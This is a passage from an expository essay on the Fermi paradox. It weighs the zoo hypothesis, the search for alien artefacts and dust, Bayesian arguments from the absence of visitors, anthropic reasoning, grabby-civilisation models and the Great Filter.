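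*Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* (Busko, 2026) offers better evidence that some flashes are real. Telescopes can distort off-centre points of light into small comet shapes, and Busko found the same distortion in the flashes. A flaw in the coating should not show this distortion. Yang and Villarroel describe the telescope in his study as German, so the result supports the Palomar claim only indirectly. Busko also says the result does not establish where the light came from.

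The most direct test would be to find the objects again, since anything in a stable high orbit in 1950 should still be there. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (Villarroel, Watters and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching inside Earth's shadow, where human satellites can't reflect sunlight. That would find probes that produce their own light, but not ones that only reflect sunlight, as the Palomar objects supposedly did. To find those, two observatories would have to photograph the same flash at the same moment and work out its distance. Until someone does this, it is an open question whether the flashes in the old photographs came from alien probes.

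### The interstellar object 3I/ATLAS

In July 2025, astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. Avi Loeb, who had earlier suggested that 'Oumuamua might be a probe, raised the same possibility for this one. Among other things, he noted that its path lay within about five degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit. Only about one in 260 objects arriving from random directions would have a path so closely aligned with that plane.

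The coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Loeb noticed it after the object had arrived, and an unusual speed, size or date could have attracted attention too. 3I/ATLAS also behaved like a comet, releasing carbon dioxide, water vapour and dust as the Sun warmed it, and growing a tail. Radio telescopes found no artificial signal from it.

Zuckerman's objection to sending a probe on a brief flyby also applies to 3I/ATLAS, which would have been a very poor probe for studying a living planet. At its original speed of about 58 kilometres a second, it would have needed more than 500,000 years to cover 100 light-years, and it never came closer to Earth than about 270 million kilometres.

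### Looking for dust from other civilisations

Crawford proposes searching the Moon's soil for dust from alien technology, which could be there even if no one has visited. Building on a 1990s suggestion by the Ukrainian astronomer Alexey Arkhipov, he argues that any civilisation working in space would produce debris. Collisions would grind some of it into specks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and the pressure of starlight would push these out of their home system. A few would eventually land on the Moon and mix into its soil. Even civilisations trying to hide might not be able to stop this dust from spreading.

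Pinault and colleagues, who include Crawford, calculated whether the specks could get here. Hardy grains with a radius of about 0.3 micrometres could travel thousands of light-years over 100 million to a billion years. Most would hit the Moon too fast to survive whole, since few grains stay intact at speeds much above 5 kilometres a second. Some would arrive more slowly, and others might leave recognisable fragments or tiny craters containing unusual metals. The top metre of lunar soil holds about 3.5 billion years' worth of arrivals.

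Researchers would search with automated microscopy and use laboratory tests to examine the composition, isotopes and internal structure of any odd grains. They would have to rule out rare minerals, contamination from the laboratory, and the paint, metal and rocket exhaust that human missions have left on the Moon. They could also miss a real artefact if an impact had melted it or its remains looked like ordinary rock.

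Pinault and colleagues calculate that finding no artificial dust in a cubic metre of soil would rule out an average of more than about a tenth of Earth's mass, roughly the mass of Mars, in long-lived artificial dust from each Sun-like star over the Galaxy's history. If only one such star in 1,000 ever had a spacefaring civilisation, each civilisation would have to scatter 100 Earth masses of dust to reach that limit, far more than the combined mass of the solar system's rocky planets. A null result would therefore be evidence against civilisations that commonly dismantle planets, but almost no evidence against ones that launch ordinary spacecraft.

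The same soil could provide a much more sensitive test of visits to the Moon itself. If a one-tonne probe had crashed there, and impacts had ground it into specks a thousandth of a millimetre wide and spread them evenly through the top metre of the Moon's soil, each cubic metre would contain about 9,000 of them. Together they would weigh less than 30 billionths of a gram, in more than a tonne and a half of soil. In practice most of the debris would stay near the crash site, so a single sample could easily miss it.

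## Whether visitors could be hiding

A search of the solar system could easily miss visitors who did not want to be found. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that we see no sign of it because extraterrestrials treat our part of space as a wilderness area or zoo.

Felton (2022), in *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, quotes Ball's reasoning that few civilisations would be at our stage of development and that the most advanced would control what happened to the rest. Humans already set land aside for wildlife and leave some isolated peoples alone. Ball wrote that the animals in a perfect zoo would not know they had keepers.

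Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Where Is Everybody?*, added a motive for hiding that he took from Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris. A superior civilisation that shared all its knowledge with us would end our development, because we would have nothing left to discover. The radio astronomer Frank Drake saw no case for an ethic of non-interference, since he found no support for one in human history and no sign that humans would adopt one when settling other planets. People do sometimes leave other species alone, as in nature reserves, but poaching shows how hard it is to make everyone do so.

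The zoo hypothesis has at least three versions:

- In a preserve, civilisations leave every living world alone, even if it has only microbes.
- In a quarantine, they avoid only young technological species. Brin, in *Xenology*, describes extraterrestrials who are waiting for humanity to mature socially. Science Frontiers quotes his comparison with a nursery, where adults speak softly so as not to disturb a child.
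- In a lone watch, a single civilisation has a probe here that keeps quiet, and nobody else has to agree to anything.

Ball treated civilisations that know about us but don't care as a separate case. They would have no reason to hide, so we could find any probe they had left here.

### Nobody to hide from

Zuckerman's limit of 10,000 applies only to civilisations interested in contact, so it does not rule out hidden ones. Their existence would, however, contradict his broader conclusion that technological civilisations are rare. He has also argued against the zoo hypothesis twice.

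Zuckerman's main objection to the zoo hypothesis concerns timing. Humans have had telescopes for a little over 400 years, about a five-millionth of the two billion years that his argument covers. He argued in 2002 that nobody can watch Earth's animals from another star, any more than a New Yorker can watch the animals in Sydney's zoo. The keepers would therefore have had to come here first, and they would have had no reason to hide from dinosaurs or trees. By the time humans appeared, they would have been living openly all over the solar system. In his paper on 'Oumuamua, Zuckerman added that the hypothesis violates the Copernican principle, because it assumes that humans have a special place in the Universe.

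This is a good reply to the quarantine version, in which visitors have no reason to hide until a technological species appears. But human ancestors were making stone tools about three million years ago, so any observers would have had plenty of warning and time to leave. To avoid discovery, they would also have had to remove their recent remains from Earth and tens of millions of years' worth from the Moon. Zuckerman doubts that visitors would leave at all, and compares them to the Polynesians who reached Hawaii and stayed. The comparison is plausible for settlers, but it doesn't apply to robotic probes, which have no attachment to a place.

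If extraterrestrials care only about technology, as Wandel proposes, they would need to stay hidden for only a few hundred or a few thousand years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024). However, few if any of their probes could have reached Earth since humans began broadcasting, so distance would explain most of the silence and hiding would add little to the explanation.

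The timing argument is weaker against the idea that Earth is a preserve. A rule against disturbing any biosphere would have kept visitors off Earth even when it had only microbes, and they would have known from space telescopes which planets to avoid. But a probe in high orbit doesn't disturb microbes, so its owners could have left it in full view. A preserve explains why nobody settled on Earth, but it explains why there is no probe in view only if the rule also banned probes or the keepers expected life on Earth to eventually be able to see them.

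A lone probe watching Earth is the hardest kind of hidden visitor to rule out. It could have left Earth orbit when humans began to study the sky, or it could always have been somewhere more remote. De Magalhães (2015), in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, notes that several researchers have suggested the asteroid belt or the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune, both of which remain almost unsearched.

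But one hidden probe can't explain why we see no sign of visitors if the Galaxy has many civilisations. Zuckerman estimates that if there were a million, about 100 should have come within 100 light-years of Earth. Suppose all 100 sent probes and each decided independently whether to hide. Each would have to be 97 per cent likely to hide for there to be even a 5 per cent chance that they all did.

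The timing argument doesn't apply to visitors who came and left long ago. They didn't need to hide, because their traces could have disappeared on their own.

### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

In 2024, Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *Nature Astronomy* that "the zoo hypothesis or nothing" may explain the apparent absence of extraterrestrials. They meant that either technological civilisations are deliberately hiding from us, or such civilisations have been very rare or have never existed throughout the Galaxy's history. Crawford restated the argument in 2026. If civilisations had been common, they would have had billions of years to take over Earth, and none did. He thinks that if they are common, the most plausible explanation is that they are deliberately hiding. He credits David Viewing with identifying the same two options in 1975.

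Crawford then argues that the zoo hypothesis doesn't work in a crowded Galaxy either, because many independent civilisations would have no reason to follow the same rule. Assuming that they would is the monocultural fallacy again. According to the 2024 article, as quoted by Centauri Dreams, the rule may have had to hold ever since the first colonising civilisation appeared, perhaps billions of years ago. At the rate that stars drift past, Earth has also had roughly 2,400 successive sets of neighbouring stars in two billion years, and any civilisations there would all have had to comply.

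Hiding would also be physically difficult. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch doubted that civilisations in a populous Galaxy could conceal all their inhabited planets, or the waste heat that any large industry gives off. Crawford concludes that technological civilisations have probably been rare, most likely because at least one biological step towards them is very improbable.

But his two options leave out civilisations that send a single probe and never settle anywhere else. The fact that nobody has taken over Earth is only weak evidence against them. The Galaxy could have had many such civilisations without any of them hiding, if their probes broke down and their traces disappeared.

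### Whether one civilisation could make the rule

Civilisations would not have to agree on a rule if one of them could impose it. Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer, proposed that the first civilisation to spread through the Galaxy could set the rules for all the others. Thomas Hair supported this idea in 2011 with a model in which civilisations appear at random times and the first may be alone for up to 300 million years.

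Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that Hair had ignored distance. Influence can't travel faster than light, so one civilisation can shape the next only if

c × time between them > distance between them.

If the second civilisation is 30,000 light-years away and builds its first radio telescope 10,000 years after the first one does, the first signal reaches it 20,000 years after it builds that telescope, when it has already developed its own customs. Forgan placed civilisations at random in a ring around the Galaxy's centre and found that the chain of influence from each civilisation to the next broke repeatedly. In 30 runs of a more detailed simulation of a Galaxy with few civilisations, the chain broke at least once every time.

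But the rule needn't pass from one civilisation to the next if the first survives long enough to tell the others directly. With a head start of 300 million years, even ships travelling at 0.01c could reach every star long before the second civilisation appeared. Forgan accepts that the first civilisation could keep the Galaxy united if it survived long enough, but considers this improbable. Zuckerman cannot easily raise that objection, because he illustrates his own argument with a civilisation that lasts a billion years.

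In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) simulated civilisations to count how many separate groups they would form. He gave each one a random position, starting date and lifetime. The earliest civilisation led the first group. A later one joined if the leader's signals reached it before it matured and while both still existed. Any civilisation the signals did not reach in time could start its own group.

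When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their starting dates had a spread (standard deviation) of 100 million years, Forgan found that each civilisation formed its own group, uninfluenced by the others, until there were more than 300 civilisations. When the spread was only a million years, more than 1,000 civilisations formed about three groups. For 500 civilisations to form a single group, their average lifetime had to be more than about 250,000 years. Forgan concluded that a single "Galactic Club" requires all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to appear close together in time. He thinks this would be an unlikely coincidence because no known process could synchronise evolution across the whole Galaxy.

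Forgan also reports that one ancient, long-lived civilisation would not be enough to unite the others. This result is less secure because he represented such a civilisation by letting lifetimes vary widely around a low average, which doesn't guarantee that the first civilisation is long-lived. No two civilisations in his ring can be more than 65,000 light-years apart, so if the first lasted a billion years, its signals would reach every civilisation that matured more than 65,000 years after it did.

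Civilisations that receive the signal might still ignore it, however. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) gives the writer James Cambias's objection that the keepers would have to tell other civilisations to stay out, and that shooting at approaching starships is a clumsy way to do it. The other side might shoot back, and if it controlled many star systems, the war would be large. Forgan thinks that if a zoo exists, one group probably imposed it on the others by political or military means.

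The keepers would also have to stop messages, because a single greeting would reveal that other civilisations exist. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) cites the finite speed of light as a difficulty for any coordinated effort to avoid contact. News of human radio has travelled only about 100 light-years, so a civilisation further away can't yet know that there is anyone here to avoid. A dissenter 1,000 light-years away might have aimed a signal at Earth 1,000 years ago, simply because the planet had oxygen. That signal would be arriving now, and the keepers near Earth would have to block it without our noticing.

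The zoo hypothesis would be coherent if a first civilisation had that much power, but much of the expansion argument would then hold too. To police every star, the civilisation would need to have already spread through the Galaxy, and it would be in or near the solar system now.

### What could count as evidence

Ball called his zoo hypothesis "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable". A visitor who arrived openly, or a deliberate signal from another star, would refute the strict version. But if the keepers are competent, we will never find them, so we could confirm that they exist only by persuading them to show themselves.

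De Magalhães proposes using ordinary radio and television stations to broadcast an invitation in several languages, asking any extraterrestrials who are listening to reply on the same frequencies. The message would acknowledge the zoo hypothesis, say that humans want contact and might need help to survive, and suggest how to answer. He argues that this adds little risk, because anyone able to receive the invitation could already receive our other broadcasts.

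A reply would settle the matter, but silence would be only weak evidence against the zoo hypothesis. The test works only if the keepers monitor our broadcasts and an invitation could change their minds. De Magalhães admits that they might still consider our values too primitive, or our lives too short for a conversation. Suppose someone thinks the zoo hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that keepers would have a 1 per cent chance of answering an invitation. If nobody answers, the probability of the hypothesis falls only to 9.9 per cent.

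Crawford suggests looking at other planets instead. Keepers might hide their machines, but hiding the biospheres in which technological species evolve would be much harder. He points out that a planet like Earth could produce dozens of such species, one after another, in the billion years or more after complex life appears. If astronomers found that rich biospheres were common but saw no technology, they might suspect that someone was concealing it.

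Crawford acknowledges that they would see the same thing if complex life almost never led to technology. He thinks interstellar probes may eventually be needed to tell the two explanations apart. Artificial dust in the Moon's soil would be more direct evidence that other civilisations had existed.

Until someone finds evidence of that kind, silence can't favour the zoo hypothesis over an empty Galaxy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

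P(zoo | silence) ÷ P(empty | silence) = [P(silence | zoo) ÷ P(silence | empty)] × [P(zoo) ÷ P(empty)].

A perfect zoo and an empty Galaxy both make silence certain, so the fraction in the first square bracket is 1 and the silence does not change the odds between them. The table gives an example with invented starting probabilities. It assumes a 10 per cent chance that we would have noticed nothing if civilisations were common and did not hide.

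| | Before considering the silence | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many civilisations, not hiding | 60% | 13% |
| No other civilisations | 30% | 65% |
| Many civilisations, all hiding | 10% | 22% |

The silence makes the zoo hypothesis more probable only because it makes a crowded Galaxy with nobody hiding less probable. An empty Galaxy is still three times as likely as a zoo, and a longer silence would not change that ratio. Someone who prefers the zoo hypothesis therefore needs separate reasons to believe that civilisations are common and that all those able to reach or signal Earth would hide.

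## How much the absence of visitors tells us

Bayes' rule can also measure how strongly non-arrival favours a Galaxy with few civilisations over one with many. The evidence multiplies the odds in favour of few by

P(no visitors | few) ÷ P(no visitors | many),

which statisticians call the Bayes factor. A factor of 100 turns even odds into 100 to 1.

Suppose that "many" means 100,000 civilisations. One in 10,000 suitable stars has passed near the Sun, so about ten of these civilisations should have come within range. If each had a 0.1 probability of sending something we would have noticed, then

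expected arrivals = 100,000 × 10^-4 × 0.1 = 1,

and the probability that nobody came is e^-1, or 37 per cent. If "few" means 100 civilisations, the expected number is 0.001, and the probability that nobody came is 99.9 per cent. The Bayes factor is 0.999 ÷ 0.37, or 2.7. Someone who began with even odds should now be 73 per cent confident that there are few.

The evidence looks far stronger against a million civilisations. The expected number of arrivals is then ten, and the probability that nobody came is 1 in 22,000, so the Bayes factor favouring 100 civilisations over a million is about 22,000. Someone who had been 99 per cent sure that there were a million civilisations rather than 100 would have to become more than 99 per cent sure that there were 100.

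### An obstacle that stops everyone

The factor of 22,000 depends on civilisations succeeding or failing independently, and they may not. If no machine can keep working for 10,000 years, for example, nobody's probe reaches us, however many civilisations try. Let q be the probability that some obstacle of this kind stops every civilisation. Then

P(no visitors | many) = q + (1 − q) × e^(−expected arrivals).

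This probability can't fall below q, however large the expected number of arrivals, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/q. The table uses an invented value, q = 0.2.

| Civilisations | Expected arrivals if nothing stops them all | Bayes factor if q = 0 | Bayes factor if q = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 10 | 22,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 million | 100 | more than 10^43 | 5.0 |

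With an obstacle this likely, the absence of visitors can shift even odds to at most 5 to 1 (83 per cent) in favour of few civilisations. Someone who began 99 per cent sure that there were a million civilisations would still be 95 per cent sure, and would conclude that the obstacle was real.

Better counts of passing stars can't raise the upper limit on the Bayes factor. Extending the range from 100 to 300 light-years multiplies the number of stars by nine, but with a million civilisations the Bayes factor stays at 5. Cutting q from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the limit to 50. A machine that had run unattended for a thousand years would lower q, so it would strengthen the argument from the absence of visitors more than another survey of stars would.

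q can reach 0.2 even if each candidate obstacle is unlikely. With five independent candidates, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent. The obstacle needn't be absolute, either. If wear cut each civilisation's chance of getting a working probe here from 0.1 to 0.0001, the average number that succeeded out of a hundred would fall from 10 to 0.01.

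Shared motives are a weaker explanation for the absence of visitors than shared physical limits, because it is a mistake, known as the monocultural fallacy, to assume that every civilisation behaves the same way. The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar objection to social explanations in *The Great Filter* (1998). A limit on how long machines can last, by contrast, would apply to every civilisation, whatever its motives.

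In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord use the same formula for what they call systematic failure, which includes our inability to recognise the signs of other civilisations. They think such failure would change their conclusions only if its probability were large. That is true for their own starting point, which gives an empty Galaxy roughly even odds, but not for someone who starts out nearly certain that civilisations are common.

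### Settlers who would have prevented us

If settlers had taken over Earth a billion years ago, humans would probably never have evolved, so we would not be here to notice. Suppose intelligent life would evolve on 1,000 planets if settlers left them alone. If settlers take 999 of those planets first, only one native species evolves, and if they take none, all 1,000 do. In both cases, every native species that evolves finds its planet unsettled. We therefore seem to learn nothing about how common settlers are from finding Earth unsettled.

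This objection weakens Hart's argument, but it doesn't apply to harmless probes. A probe that only watched from high orbit would not have stopped humans from evolving, so we could have found one, and the lack of one is ordinary evidence. The same is true of old mines in the asteroid belt or an abandoned base on the Moon. Some of the visits that Zuckerman imagines might have done more damage, for instance if a crew had stayed. If we expect ten arrivals and half of them would have kept humans from evolving, only the other five count, and the Bayes factor falls from 22,000 to e^5, or about 150.

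The objection's success, even against Hart, depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class. If that class contains only native species, all its members find their planets unsettled, and the objection stands. If it also contains settlers, a heavily settled Galaxy would have so many of them that a random observer would almost certainly be one. Our being natives would then be strong evidence against widespread settlement.

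Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers like us that it implies. In the example above, the Galaxy without settlers has 1,000 native species and the settled one has a single species, so SIA favours the unsettled Galaxy by 1,000 to 1. Hart's evidence then counts in full.

But SIA also makes a Galaxy with many civilisations more probable, and this can cancel the visit argument. A million civilisations contain about 10,000 times as many observers as 100 do. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, multiplying 10,000 by the 1 in 22,000 chance that nobody came gives odds of 0.45 to 1 for a million civilisations, so the two remain roughly equal. With a 0.2 probability of a shared obstacle, the odds become 10,000 × 0.2, or 2,000 to 1, in favour of a million. Anyone who accepts SIA and takes shared obstacles seriously should therefore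 expect that civilisations are common and that something is stopping them all from reaching Earth.

Both assumptions have awkward consequences. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which proposes that old civilisations are dormant until the Universe cools, notes that SSA leads to the doomsday argument. In this argument, our being among the humans born so far suggests that there won't be many more. SIA favours theories simply for having more observers. A third approach, full non-indexical conditioning, is based on how likely it is that somebody has exactly your memories. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), it also tends to inflate estimates of the Universe's population, although a sampling step removes that tendency.

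### Ranges instead of best guesses

People also start with very different odds. Most estimates of the number of civilisations use an equation devised by Frank Drake:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

Here R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

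Sandberg, Drexler and Ord object to the usual practice of giving each factor a single best guess. Their example has nine unknown factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guesses of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100. The chance of its having none would then be e^-100, or about 4 × 10^-44. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time. A few low draws can make the product tiny, so the typical number of civilisations is only about nine, even though the average is 100.

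Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy given by the Drake equation, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" recalculated N many times, drawing each factor in the equation at random from the values in the literature. The average was 53 million civilisations, but there was a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one, which the paper treats as our being alone in the Galaxy.

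Their own ranges are wider, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. The volume of suitable chemicals on a young planet is uncertain by a factor of at least 10^20, and the time needed to assemble a large molecule by chance grows exponentially with its size. They assign a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude to the rate at which life begins. The average N is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The table gives the resulting probabilities before and after they account for various kinds of evidence.

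| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable Universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 random stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| None using most of the starlight of any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement in our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is the least secure because it treats the absence of settlers on Earth as ordinary evidence, despite the observer-selection problem, and assumes that long-lived settlements would spread.

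The table doesn't include Zuckerman's evidence, but we can estimate its effect. With the ranges used for the table, there is a little over a one-in-five chance that the Galaxy has more than 10,000 civilisations. If non-arrival ruled out all of that, the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy would rise from 52 per cent to about 67 per cent. For someone who starts with this much uncertainty, the absence of visitors makes only a moderate difference, because a nearly empty Galaxy was already likely.

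These results depend heavily on the range of values used for the origin of life. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is 41 per cent. Finding that life began independently on Mars would rule out most of the very low values that produce this result.

### Arrivals from other galaxies

The expansion argument can extend beyond the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation able to settle its own galaxy could reach millions of others with little extra effort. The civilisation would take apart a planet like Mercury to build solar collectors around its star, then use their power to launch self-replicating probes at every galaxy within reach.

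Each probe would carry a 30-gram device that copies itself, and nearly all the rest of its mass would be fuel for braking. A fission-powered probe would need a launch mass of 35 tonnes, more than a million times the mass of that device, to stop from half the speed of light. Even so, the collectors would gather enough energy in half an hour to send two of these probes to each of 116 million galaxies. Gathering enough for faster, fusion-powered probes would take the six hours in the paper's title.

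Running the calculation backwards gives the number of galaxies from which a civilisation could have reached us by now. At half the speed of light, that number is 2.6 million for civilisations that started two billion years ago and 77 million for those that started five billion years ago. If expanding civilisations arise in only one galaxy in a thousand, it is no surprise that the Milky Way never produced one, but civilisations from 2,600 of those 2.6 million galaxies should have had time to reach us.

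Nobody has built a replicator of any size, let alone one of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg also concede that if space contained ten times as much coarse dust as they assume, probes would have trouble leaving our local group of galaxies. Adding galaxies increases the expected number of arrivals, as adding stars does, but it can't raise the ceiling of 1/q. And q should be larger here than for Zuckerman's trip of 10,000 years, because a probe from the Andromeda galaxy would take five million years even at half the speed of light.

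Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start by asking why humans have appeared so early. They assume that life must pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps in a time T grows as T^n, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars will shine about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 per cent. If the limit is 10 billion years, we are still in the earliest 11 per cent with six hard steps.

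"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes a model of "grabby" civilisations. These spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent species like us from arising there, and never die out unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. Any other species like us must therefore evolve before they arrive. The model has three unknowns: how often grabby civilisations arise, how fast they spread, and how steeply their chance of arising increases with time. The paper estimates the first from the date at which humans appeared, and the third from the history of life on Earth.

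"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses the fact that we see no grabby civilisations to estimate how fast they expand. If they expanded slowly, the regions they control would be visible from Earth, and many would look larger than the full Moon. If they expand fast, the light from a region arrives only shortly before the settlers do, so few observers live at a time when they can see it. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light therefore fit the evidence badly. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the Universe, and our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

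Quiet civilisations, which don't expand, must then be rare in our Galaxy unless almost none of them ever becomes grabby. Assuming six hard steps and quiet civilisations that last a million years, we could expect even one quiet civilisation in the Galaxy today only if they outnumbered grabby ones by more than ten million to one. For the Galaxy to contain 10,000 quiet civilisations, which is Zuckerman's limit, the ratio would have to exceed 100 billion to one.

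The model's weak points are the hard steps, which other researchers dispute, and the assumption that expansion is visible. Ivliev argues that machines might spread without changing how galaxies look, in which case we could infer little about their speed from an empty sky. Zuckerman excludes the smallest red dwarfs, but that doesn't explain why we arrived so early, because the smallest stars he keeps last about 100 billion years.

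Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out the hard steps. He considers any "infection" that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and stops the places it reaches from producing observers, with self-replicating probes as the main example. Every galaxy has the same constant chance λ per billion years of starting one. The infection takes over its home galaxy at once, spreads in all directions at speed u, and never ends. The fraction of galaxies infected by time t is

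f(t) = 1 − exp[−λ(t − t_s) − (4π/3) × n × λ × u³ × ∫ D(t′)³ dt′].

Here t_s is the earliest possible starting time, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and the integral covers every starting time t′ from t_s to t. D(t′) accounts for the expansion of the Universe, so u × D(t′) is the distance, on today's scale, that an infection starting at t′ has covered by time t. The first term in the exponent is the expected number of infections that begin in a given galaxy, and the second is the expected number that reach it from elsewhere. The rest is the Poisson formula for the probability of at least one infection.

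Kipping uses one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). His two starting times are 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which is about as long as technology took to appear on Earth, and a more cautious 7.3 billion. The table shows how rare infections can be and still fill half the Universe by today. The last column follows from his equation, because filling 99.9 per cent requires an exponent ten times as large.

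| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Half full if one infection began per | 99.9% full if one began per |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies | 24,000 galaxies |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies | 100,000 galaxies |
| nearly c | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies | 100 million galaxies |

The result depends strongly on speed, which is cubed in the equation. At 0.01c, one infection per thousand galaxies would fill half the Universe. That is still a far stricter limit than Zuckerman's but, like Hart's argument, it applies only to civilisations that keep expanding.

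Kipping accepts that under SSA our existence in an uninfected galaxy gives little reason to prefer a low λ, since observers can arise only where infections haven't reached. Under SIA, he assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to λ. The number of observers is then proportional to λ × e^(−kλ), where k is a constant, and peaks when f is 63 per cent. He concludes that SIA tacitly supports the existence of infections, because without something to suppress observers it would predict a crowded Universe, which we don't see. But he agrees that infections are not the only possible explanation. Civilisations could be numerous but kept quiet and at home by a shared obstacle, in which case λ would be zero.

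### Whether the obstacle is behind us or ahead

Ćirković (2009) writes in *Fermi's Paradox* that we are certain to learn something about humanity's future from the correct answer to the puzzle. Hanson gave the best-known reason for this in 1998. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the Universe: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion. The full sequence does not seem to have happened around any of the billion trillion stars in our past Universe, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. He called this obstacle the Great Filter.

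If the filter is at an early step, such as the origin of life, we have already passed it. If it comes between our present stage and expansion, something stops nearly every civilisation like ours, and it will probably stop us too. Hanson therefore regards signs of other life as bad news. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the filter is at the origin of life, a 10 per cent chance that it is at a later step we have already passed, and a 10 per cent chance that it is still ahead of us. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars would almost rule out the origin of life as the filter, and would raise the chance that the filter is ahead of us to about 50 per cent.

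We can't infer how hard it was for life to appear on Earth from how quickly it did. Hanson compares the steps with five combination locks that someone has one hour to open by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take an average of 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Only a species whose planet passed every step in time can study its own history, so it may find that even a very hard step happened quickly.

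Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think the filter is probably behind us. Evidence of absence lowers estimates of the most uncertain factors most, and the origin of life is the most uncertain factor in their version of the Drake equation. Depending on the evidence, their median for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while their median for the lifespan of a civilisation falls by at most about half. Their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

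Armstrong and Sandberg add that self-destruction becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of galaxies within reach grows, because every civilisation would have to destroy itself before launching its first probes. They point out that a civilisation spread through its planetary system would be much harder to destroy than one confined to a planet.

Not every obstacle ahead of us is a disaster, and some explanations of non-arrival involve no obstacle at all.

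| Explanation | What it suggests about our future |
| --- | --- |
| Life or intelligence rarely arises | No particular danger |
| Civilisations destroy themselves | We probably will too |
| Starships wear out on the way | We may last a long time, but near the Sun |
| Fast growth ends in collapse | We will have to slow down to survive |
| Visitors came and their traces vanished | We may be able to travel too |
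| Extraterrestrials are hiding | Our expansion may need their consent |
| Expanding civilisations haven't arrived yet | Our descendants may eventually meet them |

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that the first civilisation to expand may leave no room for others, and that we may see nobody because we are the first. He calls the future this predicts for us "even worse than extinction".

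The lack of a probe in Earth orbit is a much milder warning than the lack of any expansion. Zuckerman's limit of 10,000 civilisations is met if at most one in two million old, single, Sun-like stars has a civilisation interested in contact at any given time, whereas Hanson's filter has to prevent every civilisation in a billion trillion star systems from expanding. The obstacle in Zuckerman's case also doesn't have to be fatal, because a civilisation could live for a billion years without ever building a machine that lasts for 10,000 years.
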